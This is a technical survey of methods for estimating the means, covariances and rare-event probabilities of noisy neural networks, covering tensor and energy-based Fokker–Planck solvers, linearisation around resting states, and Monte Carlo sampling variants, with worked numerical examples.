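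More importantly, every drift in these tests is zero, linear, or linear after taking logarithms of the state. The exact densities are Gaussians, mixtures of two Gaussians, or log-normal distributions, and short matrix formulas give their means and covariances. The tests therefore show that the method can follow a Gaussian-like density in 100 dimensions, but we can infer little from them about a network of 100 tanh units. They also run only to t = 1 or t = 2. In the one-dimensional test, the mean at t = 2 is still 0.41, while the stationary mean is 0. Wu and Liao say that high accuracy over longer times in higher dimensions remains difficult.

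### Tensor networks and the weak form

Two methods from October 2026 go straight for the stationary density. Shao and Xu (2026), in *Weak Adversarial Tensor Neural Network for High-Dimensional Fokker-Planck Equations*, write it as a weighted sum of products of one-dimensional densities:

p(x) = Σᵣ αᵣ p₁ᵣ(x₁) p₂ᵣ(x₂) ⋯ p_Nᵣ(x_N).

Small neural networks represent the one-dimensional factors pᵢᵣ, and p is a weighted sum of 64 or 128 products of these factors. Each factor is positive and integrates to one, and the weights αᵣ are positive and add up to one, so p is a proper density from the start. The integral of each product is the product of one-dimensional integrals, so with 96 points per coordinate, integrating over 20 dimensions takes 1,920 points instead of 96²⁰ (about 4 × 10³⁹).

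Shao and Xu do not use the squared residual. They multiply the equation by a test function g and integrate by parts, which leaves the condition

∫ J · ∇g dx = 0,

where J is the current. This *weak form* must hold for every smooth g. In the tanh example with g = x²/2, it says that −E[x²] + 2E[x tanh x] + 2 = 0. The exact density has E[x²] = 6 and E[x tanh x] = 2, so it passes. A single Gaussian with mean 0 and the correct variance of 6 gives −0.33 and fails.

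It is impossible to check every test function g, so a second network searches for those where the current density violates the weak form most, relative to the size of g. Training alternates between the two networks, so the method is called adversarial. In 20 dimensions, the weak form needs 420 kinds of integral, compared with 168,400 for the squared residual.

Shao and Xu compare their method, WATNN, with FPNN, which trains a score-based network on simulated samples. The errors are average relative errors of the density at test points, and the times are for one A100 graphics processor:

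| Test | WATNN error | WATNN time | Best FPNN error | FPNN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dimensions, one peak | 1.50% | 131 s | 4.69% | 666 s |
| 6 dimensions, four peaks | 1.13% | 122 s | 13.88% | 124 s |
| 10 dimensions, two peaks | 1.20% | 167 s | 20.74% | 142 s |
| 20 dimensions, four peaks | 4.31% | 611 s | 73.02% | 657 s |

In 20 dimensions, other network shapes trained for the same number of steps gave errors of up to 23%. Someone without the exact density could not have used these errors to pick the best shape.

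These tests are nonlinear, but they are easier than one would expect from their dimensions. All four drifts come from a potential, and in each the coordinates interact only within small groups. The 20-dimensional density is a product of five four-variable densities, so one could solve five separate equations, each on a grid of 10⁸ (100⁴) points. A recurrent network in which every neuron influences every other does not split into independent groups like this.

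### Energy-based training

Kong, Qin and Xie (2026), in *Energetic Variational Deep Learning for Solving High-Dimensional Stationary Fokker-Planck Equations*, use the fact that a system with a potential and equal, independent noise on all coordinates has zero current in its steady state. Their loss is

∫ |J|²/p dx / ∫ p dx,

which is the average squared velocity of the probability. It needs only first derivatives of the density. Multiplying p by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, so the scale has to come from somewhere else, and Kong and colleagues take it from simulation. They run thousands of noisy trajectories, sort the states into a histogram, and train the network on the histogram first. Then they alternate between the histogram and the energy loss, and finish with a more precise optimiser.

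*Beyond Residuals* (2026) describes a related energy method with the same restriction to drifts derived from a potential. Kong and colleagues also handle drifts with a circulating part. If that part is perpendicular to the gradient of the potential everywhere, they put only the gradient part into the loss. For other drifts they use the weak form, with a fixed list of test functions instead of an adversary.

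They measure the average relative error where the density is above 1% of its peak:

| Test | Dimensions | Simulated data only | Equation only | Data, equation and final refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wells | 2 | 7.2% | 47.9% | 0.35% |
| Two wells, rotating drift | 2 | 11.3% | 97.5% | 0.48% |
| Gene regulation | 2 | 5.4% | 34.8% | 0.75% |
| Four wells | 4 | 8.2% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| General circulating drift | 4 | 10.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% |
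| One well | 8 | 19.6% | 23.2% | 1.2% |

Using the equation alone gave poor results in five of the six tests, so the method needs the simulated trajectories. Kong and colleagues report no run times for these experiments.

The eight-dimensional test is easier than it looks. Its potential is a quadratic bowl with small ripples that change the density by at most about 0.04%, so the solution is practically a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The error measure also excludes the region where the density is below 1% of its peak. In eight dimensions, that region holds about a third of a Gaussian's probability and contributes more than a third of the variances.

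### Recurrent networks with asymmetric weights

None of the three papers tests its method on a recurrent neural network with asymmetric weights, and there appears to be no published test of a neural or tensor solver on one. The nearest cases are Wu and Liao's linear two-dimensional systems, which have asymmetric couplings, and Kong and colleagues' four-dimensional circulating drift, which they constructed to have a known density. The gene-regulation test resembles a small network of two units that each excite themselves through an S-shaped function, but the coupling between the units is linear and symmetric, so the drift has a potential.

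One reason is probably that these networks lack exact answers to check solvers against. *An optimization-based equilibrium measure describes non-equilibrium steady state dynamics* replaces the density with one concentrated where the network changes slowly, instead of solving for it.

Studies that apply the Fokker–Planck equation to neural models tend to treat simpler cases. *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* (2024) computes and plots the stationary density of a classic Hopfield network, which has symmetric weights. *Numerical stationary states for nonlocal Fokker-Planck equations via fixed points* (2026) includes a neural model without a potential, but describes the whole population by a density of two variables, an angle and an activity level.

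There is no obvious obstacle to trying WATNN on a network. It requires a drift made of sums of products of one-variable functions, and the standard drift −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ h(xⱼ) + bᵢ has that form, whatever the weights. The other common form, −x + h(Wx), does not, because h acts on a sum. Nobody knows how many products the density of a strongly coupled network would need. Networks with drift −x + Wᵀ tanh(Wx) and noise √2 dB give some idea. Their exact density has 2ᴷ Gaussian terms for K intermediate units, so 64 terms are enough for K = 6, but K = 20 could take about a million.

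### If only the mean and covariance are wanted

The mean and covariance of 100 neurons consist of 5,150 numbers. A density contains far more information, and the moments must still be extracted from it after training. With A-PFRM, this means drawing starting points, moving them along the learned flow and averaging the results. The averages have sampling error plus the error of the learned flow. Simulating the noisy neural network directly avoids the second error and requires no training.

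The tensor form is more convenient. If mᵢᵣ is the mean of the factor pᵢᵣ, then

E[xᵢ] = Σᵣ αᵣ mᵢᵣ,  E[xᵢxⱼ] = Σᵣ αᵣ mᵢᵣ mⱼᵣ for i ≠ j,

and the variances need only the one-dimensional second moments. The stationary density of the tanh example already has this form, with two terms. Sums of products can also carry correlations. An equal mixture of two such terms in two dimensions, centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), has a covariance of 4. Shao and Xu report no moments, so it is unknown how an error of 1% or 4% in the density translates into an error in the covariance.

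The case for Kong and colleagues' method is weaker, because in eight dimensions their histogram already contains 7.3 million simulated states. Even if only one in a hundred were effectively independent, averaging over them directly would give each variance to within about 0.5%, so the user would have the covariance before training began.

A trained solver makes more sense for someone who needs the same statistics under many conditions. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning framework for jointly solving transient Fokker-Planck equations*, train one model for a whole range of system parameters, starting distributions and times, without simulated trajectories. It outputs the weights, means and variances of a Gaussian mixture, and simple sums of these give the overall mean and covariance. After training, it produces a density about 10,000 times faster than simulation on a graphics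 processor. For a single network with fixed weights, this speedup does not make up for the time spent on training.

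## Linearisation around a typical state

*Linearisation*, which statisticians also call the delta method, takes the least computation of any way to estimate a network's output statistics, and it doesn't require the density. A smooth network is almost linear near a typical input or state, so one can replace it by its tangent there and use the matrix formulas for linear networks. This works when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the network's slope changes appreciably.

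### The tangent of a static network

Let the input x have mean μ and covariance C, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ at x = μ, the Jacobian. Close to μ,

f(x) ≈ f(μ) + J(x − μ).

The right-hand side is an affine map, so the output has approximately the mean f(μ) and the covariance J C Jᵀ. Computing the mean takes one run of the network, and computing J takes one backward pass per output. Propagating the full covariance layer by layer gives the same answer, but Kuang and Lin note that the number of steps this takes is cubic in the width of the layers.

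The next term of the Taylor series shows the error in the mean. With H for the matrix of second derivatives of one output, and z = x − μ, the term is ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ. Its average does not vanish, so

E[f(x)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

For a single unit tanh x whose input has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, linearisation gives a mean output of 0.462. The second derivative at the input mean is −0.727, so the second-order correction is −0.0145, and the corrected mean of 0.448 agrees with the exact mean to three decimals. Halving the standard deviation divides the linearisation error by about four.

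Linearisation also gets the variance wrong. Kuang and Lin use the one-unit network sin(x), where x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². Linearisation predicts an output variance of σ², but the true value is (1 − e^(−2σ²))/2. For σ² = 0.01, the predicted and true variances are 0.01 and 0.0099. For σ² = 1 they are 1 and 0.43, and for σ² = 100 they are 100 and 0.5. The true variance stays small because sin(x) always lies between −1 and 1.

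They also measured the error on 36 random networks with three inputs and either five hidden layers of 400 units or 20 layers of 100. For each network, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Gaussian that linearisation predicts and the Gaussian with the true mean and variance, and did the same for their own layer-by-layer Gaussian method. At an input variance of 100, the median divergence for linearisation was about 340 times the median for their method. At 0.01, where linearisation should do well, its divergence was still larger in all 32 cases with finite results. The other four were presumably the networks of step functions, whose slope is zero, so linearisation predicts zero variance and the divergence is infinite.

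### Inputs near a kink

The Taylor argument needs second derivatives, and a ReLU has none at zero. For a ReLU whose input has standard deviation 1, the tangent and the exact formulas compare as follows:

| Mean input | Mean, tangent | Mean, exact | Variance, tangent | Variance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0684 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3989 | 0 or 1 | 0.3408 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0833 | 1 | 0.7511 |
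| 2 | 2 | 2.0085 | 1 | 0.9602 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0004 | 1 | 0.9975 |

The tangent is a nearly perfect approximation when the typical state is three standard deviations from the kink. When the typical state is at the kink, the error in the mean is 0.3989σ. This error is proportional to σ, not σ², so reducing the noise never makes it small relative to the spread.

According to a theorem in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024), the tangent nevertheless gives the best Gaussian approximation to the output of a single ReLU, as measured by total variation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a mean input of 1, the tangent's Gaussian has exactly the right density for all positive outputs and misses only the spike at zero, so its distance from the true distribution is 0.159. The Gaussian with the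 correct mean and variance has a distance of 0.181, but it is still the better choice for estimating those two quantities.

In the ReLU example, y = ReLU(|x| − 1) with x standard normal, the output is zero between the kinks at x = ±1. The tangent at the mean input x = 0 therefore has height 0 and slope 0, so linearisation gives a mean and variance of 0. The exact values are 0.1666 and 0.1229, because inputs beyond the kinks produce nonzero outputs. If the input had a standard deviation of 1/3, the true mean would be only 0.0003, and 0 would be a fair approximation. Linearisation also works better if the input's mean is moved to 3, where it gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, against exact values of 2.0085 and 0.960.

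### Trained networks with noisy inputs

Trained networks have many kinks, and an input may be close to some of them. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (Diamzon and Venturi, 2025) tested linearisation on networks of leaky ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. The tangent is exact as long as the noise keeps x in one activation region, where no unit's input changes sign.

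Diamzon and Venturi trained networks with 1, 5 and 20 hidden layers of 64 units to imitate a mathematical operator that turns one function into another, with each function represented by its values at 31 points. They then fixed one input and added independent noise, uniform between −β and β, to each of its 31 entries. This noise has variance β²/3, so under linearisation the covariance of outputs i and j is (β²/3) qᵢ · qⱼ, where qᵢ is row i of the Jacobian J. They compared the results with 100,000 random runs.

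For a nonlinear operator, the output densities began to depart slightly from the tangent's prediction at β = 1, with heavier tails and less symmetry in places. A table gives the correlations between five of the outputs at β = 1.5. Six of the ten match the sampled values to two decimals. The other four all involve the same output and are off by 0.02 to 0.05, for example −0.82 instead of −0.77. Correlations don't measure the size of the variances, and the table gives no errors for the means or variances. For a linear operator, the densities agreed well even at β = 2, as expected, because a network trained to imitate a linear map is itself nearly linear.

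Diamzon and Venturi also conclude that linearisation works best for deep networks, because their measured error shrank as they added layers. But their formula counts only the error added by the last layer and omits errors that reach the output from earlier layers, so the decrease does not show that the total error falls with depth. The output densities differed from the prediction by about the same amount at every depth.

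### Repeated application and uncertain weights

In August 2026 Janice Adams and Venturi extended the method, in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, to networks that predict the next state of a system from the present one and then take their own output as the next input. Both the starting state and the weights are random, but the weights stay the same throughout a run. Linearising every step around the mean path gives a recursion for the state covariance Σ and the covariance K between state and weights:

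Σ′ = JₓΣJₓᵀ + J_w S J_wᵀ + JₓK J_wᵀ + J_w KᵀJₓᵀ,  K′ = JₓK + J_w S.

Here S is the fixed covariance of the weights, Jₓ and J_w hold the derivatives with respect to the state and the weights, and a prime marks the next step.

The term K matters even if the state and weights start out independent. For example, in the one-weight model x′ = wx, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.01 and x starts at 1, the state after ten steps is w¹⁰, which has variance 0.0101. The recursion gives 0.0100, but setting K to zero gives 0.0010, because that amounts to drawing a new weight at every step.

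The experiments used chaotic systems, in which nearby paths separate exponentially. For the three-variable Lorenz system, the network had about 9,000 weights and took steps of 0.01 time units. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the starting state and 0.000128 for the weights, the latter a hundred times what Adams and Venturi estimated from the last stage of training. The recursion first overestimated the variance and then became unstable at about t = 2, well before t = 5.11, when small errors have grown a hundredfold. The true paths stay in a bounded region, but a linear recursion does not limit how far the variance can grow.

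Adams and Venturi fixed this by linearising around many paths. They gave each of 1,000 starting points its own small Gaussian. Every 20 steps, they drew new points from these Gaussians and reset the covariances to zero. The mean and covariance closely followed those of 3,000 random runs up to the time horizon, and as few as 100 points gave comparable results.

The repair takes a lot of memory and time. For a 200-variable model of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with 300,000 weights, the matrices K for 100 points take about 48 gigabytes, and 500 steps took 13 hours. Leaving K out saved the memory but substantially underestimated the variance. The 3,000 random runs used for comparison need about 4.5 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in minutes, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the linearised version here.

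### A noisy network near its resting state

For the noisy dynamical network dx = (−x + W h(x) + b) dt + G dB, the natural place for the tangent is a fixed point x*, a state where the drift is zero. One can usually find it by running the network without noise until it settles. Near x*, the deviation z = x − x* follows approximately

dz = −Az dt + G dB,  A = I − W diag(h′(x*)),

where diag(h′(x*)) is the diagonal matrix of the slopes. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, so the stationary mean is x* and the covariance C solves the Lyapunov equation AC + CAᵀ = GGᵀ. For a single neuron with dx = (−x + ½ tanh x) dt + 0.2 dB, the fixed point is 0, A is ½ and the predicted variance is 0.040. The exact one is 0.039.

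The mean has an error of the same kind as in a static network. In the steady state the average drift must vanish, and expanding it to second order gives the shift of the mean away from x*:

δ ≈ ½ A⁻¹W v,  vⱼ = h″(xⱼ*) Cⱼⱼ.

Lai (2026), in *Steady-State Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Noisy Network Dynamics*, made the same point for general networks and checked it in simulations with 100 nodes. Each node followed the growth law rx(1 − x) and was coupled to others with random positive and negative weights. The measured shifts in the mean were of the same order as the variances. For one uncoupled node, the average of x(1 − x) must be zero, so the mean is below the resting value of 1 by about the variance.

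*The convergence of stochastic differential equations to their linearisation* (Blake, Maclean and Balasuriya, 2023) bounds the error of linearisation for noise of size ε and a known starting state. At any fixed time, the typical distance between the true path and the linearised one is at most a constant times ε², while the fluctuations are of size ε. The drift must have bounded first and second derivatives, a condition that tanh networks satisfy and ReLU networks do not. The constant depends on the time, so the theorem does not cover the stationary distribution.

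A kink in the drift at the fixed point can make linearisation inaccurate. The neuron dx = (−x + ½ ReLU(x)) dt + √2 dB has a fixed point at 0, where the slope of the drift is −1 on the left and −½ on the right. Linearisation gives a stationary mean of 0 and a variance of 1 or 2, depending on which slope is used. The exact mean is 0.33 and the exact variance is 1.48.

### Two resting states

The tanh example, dx = (−x + 2 tanh x) dt + 2 dB, has an exact stationary mean of 0 and variance of 6. The drift is zero at the mean, x = 0, but its slope there is +1, so it pushes the state away from this point. The variance formula then gives −2, which is impossible. At the stable fixed point x* = 1.915 the slope is −0.834, and linearisation gives a variance of 4/(2 × 0.834) = 2.40. The predicted mean is 1.915 instead of 0, and the predicted variance is too small by a factor of 2.5. The second-order correction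 lowers the predicted mean to 1.46, which does not describe the neuron's upper state any better, because the average of the positive states is 2.10.

Placing a Gaussian of equal weight at each of the two stable points, ±1.915, gives a total variance of 2.40 + 1.915² = 6.07, which is very close to 6. But the equal weights come from the symmetry of the example. With a bias of 0.2 in the drift, the exact density is a mixture of two Gaussians with weights of 60% and 40%, and the two tangents don't determine these weights. *Analytic methods for modeling stochastic regulatory networks* (2010) describes the same limitation for models of gene regulation.

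With weaker noise, the observed distribution depends on how long one watches. When the noise term is reduced from 2 dB to 0.5 dB, the positive states have mean 1.87 and variance 0.17, and linearisation gives 1.915 and 0.15. By Kramers' formula for escape over a barrier, the neuron changes sides about once in 1,300 time units at 0.5 dB and about once in eight billion at 0.25 dB. If a time unit is 20 milliseconds, these times are 26 seconds and about five years. An experimenter who records for ten minutes would see the full two-sided distribution at 0.5 dB and a single narrow peak at 0.25 dB. *Deterministic continutation of stochastic metastable equilibria via Lyapunov equations and ellipsoids* (2011) uses linearisation in this restricted sense, with the Lyapunov equation giving the shape of an ellipsoid around the resting point in which the state stays with high probability.

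### Cortical neurons

Whether real neurons fluctuate little enough for linearisation is a question of measured numbers, and Hennequin and Lengyel made an estimate. Experimenters count a neuron's spikes in a time window over many trials and divide the variance of the count by its mean. This ratio, the Fano factor, is 1 if spikes occur at random at a constant rate, and any excess comes from fluctuations of the rate. If the rate has mean ν and variance Λ, and its correlation with its own past decays exponentially with time constant τ, then for a window of length T

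F ≈ 1 + (2τΛ/ν) [1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))].

Hennequin and Lengyel use typical values for spontaneous cortical activity: a mean rate of 5 Hz, a window of 50 milliseconds, a Fano factor of 1.5 and a time constant of 40 milliseconds. The standard deviation of the rate is then about 8.5 Hz, larger than the mean. Even a Fano factor of 1.1 would give 3.8 Hz.

A rate cannot be negative, but a Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 8.5 would be negative 28% of the time. The rate must therefore often be exactly zero, with the membrane potential below the firing threshold. If the rate is a ReLU of the potential, this mean and standard deviation imply that the mean potential is 0.22 standard deviations below the threshold and the neuron is silent 59% of the time. Linearising at the mean potential would then give a rate of 0 Hz with no fluctuations, failing as it did in the ReLU example. Hennequin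 and Lengyel warn that linearised dynamics can become very inaccurate in this regime, though they did not measure the error. They developed a Gaussian closure for this regime instead.

A linear model may still give the right covariance for a strongly nonlinear network if it is not obtained by linearising around a resting state. Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, showed that the covariance of a large network with independent random couplings matches that of a linear network with the same couplings and independent noise.

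## Sampling

Monte Carlo sampling estimates output statistics by averaging over random runs of the network, without linearising it or computing a probability density. It works at any depth and width and with any nonlinearity, as long as the output has a finite variance. The samples also provide an estimate of the sampling error, whereas linearisation provides no estimate of its error.

### The error of an average

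Let y₁, …, yₙ be the outputs for n independent random inputs, and let the output have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimate of the mean is

μ̂ = (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n.

The estimate μ̂ is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible sets of samples is μ, because every yₖ has mean μ. The variances of independent samples add, so the sum of the n samples has variance nσ² and μ̂ has variance σ²/n. The typical error is therefore σ/√n.

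The number of inputs does not appear in this formula. *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) contrasts this with grids and other fixed rules. Bakhvalov proved in 1959 that, for functions of s inputs with r bounded derivatives, no fixed rule can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−r/s). With 256 inputs and r = 2, halving the guaranteed error would take 2¹²⁸ times as many points. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many points for any number of inputs.

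Convergence is slow, though, because each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many runs. In Thompson and McCrory's battery test, the measured exponents of n were −0.504 for the mean and −0.497 for the variance; theory predicts −0.5 for both.

The relative error is the typical error divided by the size of the mean, σ/(|μ|√n). In the ReLU example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1), the mean is 0.1666 and the variance 0.1229, so σ²/μ² = 4.43. A relative error of 1% requires n = 4.43/0.01², or about 44,000 runs. In the tanh example the mean is 0, so the relative error is undefined and the target has to be an absolute error.

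σ is unknown in advance but can be estimated from the same runs. The sum of (yₖ − μ̂)² divided by n − 1 is an unbiased estimate s² of σ², and for large n the interval μ̂ ± 1.96 s/√n contains the true mean about 95% of the time.

The variance estimate has its own sampling error. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, work with dropout networks, which switch off random units in each run, and give a formula that holds for any random output:

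Var(s²) = (1/n) [μ₄ − σ⁴(n − 3)/(n − 1)],  μ₄ = E[(y − μ)⁴].

For a Gaussian output, μ₄ is 3σ⁴, and estimating the variance with a relative error of 1% takes about 20,000 runs. In the ReLU example, most outputs are zero and a few are large, so μ₄ is 11.3σ⁴ and the same accuracy takes about 103,000 runs.

### Covariance matrices

For a network with d outputs, the estimated covariance matrix is

Ĉ = Σₖ (yₖ − μ̂)(yₖ − μ̂)ᵀ / (n − 1).

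Each entry of the estimated covariance matrix has an error that shrinks as 1/√n with the number of samples n, whatever the number of outputs d, but estimating the whole matrix to a given relative error takes more samples when d is larger. Suppose the outputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the true covariance is the identity matrix. The estimate of each off-diagonal entry has variance 1/(n − 1), and the estimate of each diagonal entry has variance 2/(n − 1). Adding these up gives an expected total squared error of d(d + 1)/(n − 1). The squared entries of the true matrix add up to d, so the relative squared error is (d + 1)/(n − 1). A relative error of 10%, which is a relative squared error of 0.01, therefore takes about 200 samples for one output, 10,100 for 100 outputs and 100,100 for 1,000.

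The variance of any combination of outputs chosen beforehand, such as their sum, is no harder to estimate in high dimension. But the estimate can be biased if the combination is chosen after looking at the samples. People often look for the direction in which the output varies most, and the sample variance along the direction they find tends to be too large. With ten samples per output and many outputs, if all the true variances are 1, the estimated variances along the principal directions of Ĉ range from about 0.47 to 1.73.

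With too few samples, Ĉ is also singular. Each sample contributes a matrix of rank one, and the deviations yₖ − μ̂ add up to zero, so the rank of Ĉ is at most n − 1. With 50 samples of 100 outputs, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 51 independent directions, so Ĉ lacks the inverse needed to write down a Gaussian density. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes Ĉ invertible, but the variance in those directions is then determined by the chosen multiple rather than the data.

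### Simulating a noisy network

For a noisy dynamical network, the usual way to draw samples is the *Euler–Maruyama method*, which is the time-step recipe from the network's definition carried out on a computer:

1. Choose a starting state x and a time step ε.
2. Move x by ε times the drift plus fresh noise with covariance εGGᵀ, over and over, until the distribution of x has stopped changing, and throw these early states away.
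3. Continue, and average x and the products xᵢxⱼ over time, over many separate runs, or both.

The time step introduces a bias that taking more samples does not remove. For a single neuron dx = −x dt + √2 dB, one step of size ε changes the variance from v to (1 − ε)²v + 2ε. Setting the two equal gives a stationary variance of 1/(1 − ε/2), while the true value is 1. The result is 5% too large for ε = 0.1 and 0.5% too large for ε = 0.01, and for ε of 2 or more the variance grows without limit. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the bias of an average is proportional to ε, which *A weighted multilevel Monte Carlo method* (2024) calls weak order 1. For the tanh example, dx = (−x + 2 tanh x) dt + 2 dB, a first-order calculation gives a variance of about 6 + 0.41ε, so the bias is less than 1% even at ε = 0.1.

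Other time-stepping schemes may have a smaller bias. In *A Selective Review of Modern Stochastic Modeling* (2025), an implicit scheme, which evaluates the drift at the end of the step, approached the stationary average faster and more closely than Euler–Maruyama. But the implicit run used a step of 0.01 and the Euler–Maruyama run a step of 0.1, so the smaller step may explain some or all of the improvement.

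The waiting time in step 2 depends on the slowest process in the network. If the neuron in the tanh example starts at x = 2, its mean falls by a factor of e roughly every 3.5 time units, and after 20 units about 0.3% of the initial offset is left. For a large network nobody knows this time beforehand. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, faced the same problem with long chains of correlated samples from a small language model. They discarded the first 10% of each chain and then computed the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the spread between chains with the spread within them and is close to 1 when the chains agree. They dropped the samples wherever it reached 1.1. The check can fail when all the chains start in the same place, because chains that have not yet left it may also agree.

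Successive states are also nearly identical, so a long run contains far fewer independent samples than steps. This correlation multiplies the variance of the mean by 1 + 2Σρⱼ, where ρⱼ is the correlation between states j steps apart. For the tanh example, this gives one independent sample per 6.7 time units. A run of a million steps with ε = 0.01 lasts 10,000 time units and is equivalent to about 1,500 independent samples, so the estimated mean has a typical error of 0.06, not the 0.0024 obtained by using n = 1,000,000 in σ/√n.

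Weak noise makes this much worse. At 0.5 dB instead of 2 dB, a run of 100 time units usually stays on one side and gives a variance near 0.17, but the true variance is about 3.7. Estimating the share of time on each side to within five percentage points takes about 130,000 time units, or 13 million steps. At 0.25 dB, the neuron almost never changes sides, so direct simulation is impractical.

Starting half of the runs on each side helps only if the true shares happen to be equal. With a bias of 0.2 added to the drift at 0.25 dB, practically all of the stationary probability is on the positive side. But a neuron that starts on the negative side stays there for roughly 200,000 time units, so runs of 1,000 units would show the even split they started with.

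### Rare events

Sampling estimates the probability p of an event, such as the output exceeding a safety limit, by the fraction of n samples in which it occurs. The chance that it never occurs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. If p is 1/(100n), the estimate is therefore 0 about 99% of the time. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such an estimate cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The typical error of the estimate is about √(p/n), while the error from guessing zero is p. The first is larger when p is below 1/n, which is why Wu and colleagues found sampling worse than guessing zero in that range.

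In the ReLU example, y exceeds 4 with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The 44,000 runs that give the mean to within 1% would miss this event 97.5% of the time. Estimating the event's probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 170 million runs.

Rare events can also make estimates of ordinary output statistics wrong. If a network outputs a million for one input in a million and 0 for the rest, its mean output is 1. With 44,000 samples, there is a 96% chance that every output is 0. The estimated mean and its estimated error are then both 0, so nothing in the samples shows that the estimate is wrong.

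*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and corrects for this with weights. For any function g,

E_p[g(x)] = E_q[g(x) p(x)/q(x)],

provided q is positive wherever g(x)p(x) is not zero. The estimate stays unbiased, and the hope is that its variance is smaller. To estimate the probability that y exceeds 4, which happens when x is above 5 or below −5, draw x from a normal distribution centred at 5. Average the weight e^(12.5 − 5x) over the samples above 5, counting the others as zero, and double the result for the negative side. About 570 runs then give a relative error of 10%, instead of 170 million.

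Importance sampling only works if one knows where the event happens. Someone who did not know that it also happens on the negative side, and so did not double the estimate, would almost certainly get half the true probability, with a small estimated error. In real networks, most of the work is finding the right inputs. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find inputs that make small language models produce a chosen word fragment, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed 65,536 runs for estimation and used 4.3 billion to obtain the true values. Importance sampling came closer than the alternatives they tried, but before scoring they adjusted all estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a user would not normally have.

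Dorman and colleagues compared plain sampling with importance sampling by estimating how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, using about 400 million tokens for each method. Importance sampling reached densities orders of magnitude lower. In the far tails, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when the sampling chains were doubled in length, so these are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

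### Quasi-Monte Carlo

Random points form clumps and leave gaps. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* replaces them with points that fill the space evenly. In one dimension, the van der Corput sequence takes the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … in binary and writes their digits in reverse order after the binary point, which gives 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, …. Each new point falls into a gap. Applying the inverse of Φ to evenly spread points between 0 and 1 gives a sample from a normal distribution with fewer clumps and gaps than a random one. For the ReLU example, points at the midpoints of 16 equal intervals give a mean of 0.149, an error of 0.018, while 16 random runs have a typical error of 0.088.

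A fixed set of sample points gives no estimate of its own error. Owen recommends randomising the points so that each is uniformly distributed while the set stays even, and repeating this about ten times. The spread of the results measures the error. On five engineering formulas with six to ten inputs, 10,240 runs with randomised points gave a variance between 3.4 and about two million times lower than the same number of runs with plain sampling. Many of these sets are designed for sizes that are powers of two, so 1,000 points can do worse than 512.

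Gains this large depend on the function being close to a sum of terms that each involve only a few inputs. Neural networks mix all their inputs in the first layer, and the measured gain is much smaller. On random ReLU networks with 256 inputs, Wu and colleagues found that quasi-Monte Carlo reduced the mean squared error by a factor of one to ten, far less than their cumulant method did. However, *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* (2026) derives an error rate that does not depend on the number of inputs for tanh networks with random weights. Trained weights may behave differently.

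Noisy networks are harder still, because every neuron needs a new random number at every step. A run of 1,000 steps with 100 neurons depends on 100,000 random numbers. *Variance Reduction in the Fokker-Planck Particle Method for Rarefied Gases* (2026) uses evenly spread points in a gas simulation that advances many particles together, but a gas particle has far fewer variables than a network.

### Multilevel Monte Carlo

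Reaching an error of δ with Euler–Maruyama takes about 1/δ² runs to control the sampling error and about 1/δ steps per run to control the bias. *An Introduction to Multilevel Monte Carlo for Option Valuation* (2015) therefore gives the total computation as proportional to δ⁻³, so halving the error takes eight times as much.

*Multilevel Monte Carlo* does most of its runs with large steps and corrects their bias with a few expensive ones. For an average over one fine and one coarse simulation,

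E[g(x_fine)] = E[g(x_coarse)] + E[g(x_fine) − g(x_coarse)].

The coarse average needs many runs, but each takes little computation. The correction needs few runs if the difference has a small variance. To keep that variance small, both simulations must use the same Brownian path, so the noise in one coarse step is the sum of the noise in two fine steps. For the neuron dx = −x dt + √2 dB with steps of 0.05 and 0.1, the difference between the two states then has a variance of about 0.001, compared with about 2.1 for separate noise. *Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for applications in finance* (Giles and Szpruch, 2012) describes how to extend the method to ever coarser simulations, down to a single step for the whole interval. This reduces the computation to about δ⁻²(log δ)², which is about 20 times less for δ = 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

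Multilevel sampling helps only if the levels differ in the compute needed per run. Pim and Pryer built their levels from averages of 4, 8 and 16 dropout runs, but every run takes the same compute. For a total of 1,000 runs, their formulas imply that the estimated mean has 5.8 times the variance of a plain average of all 1,000.

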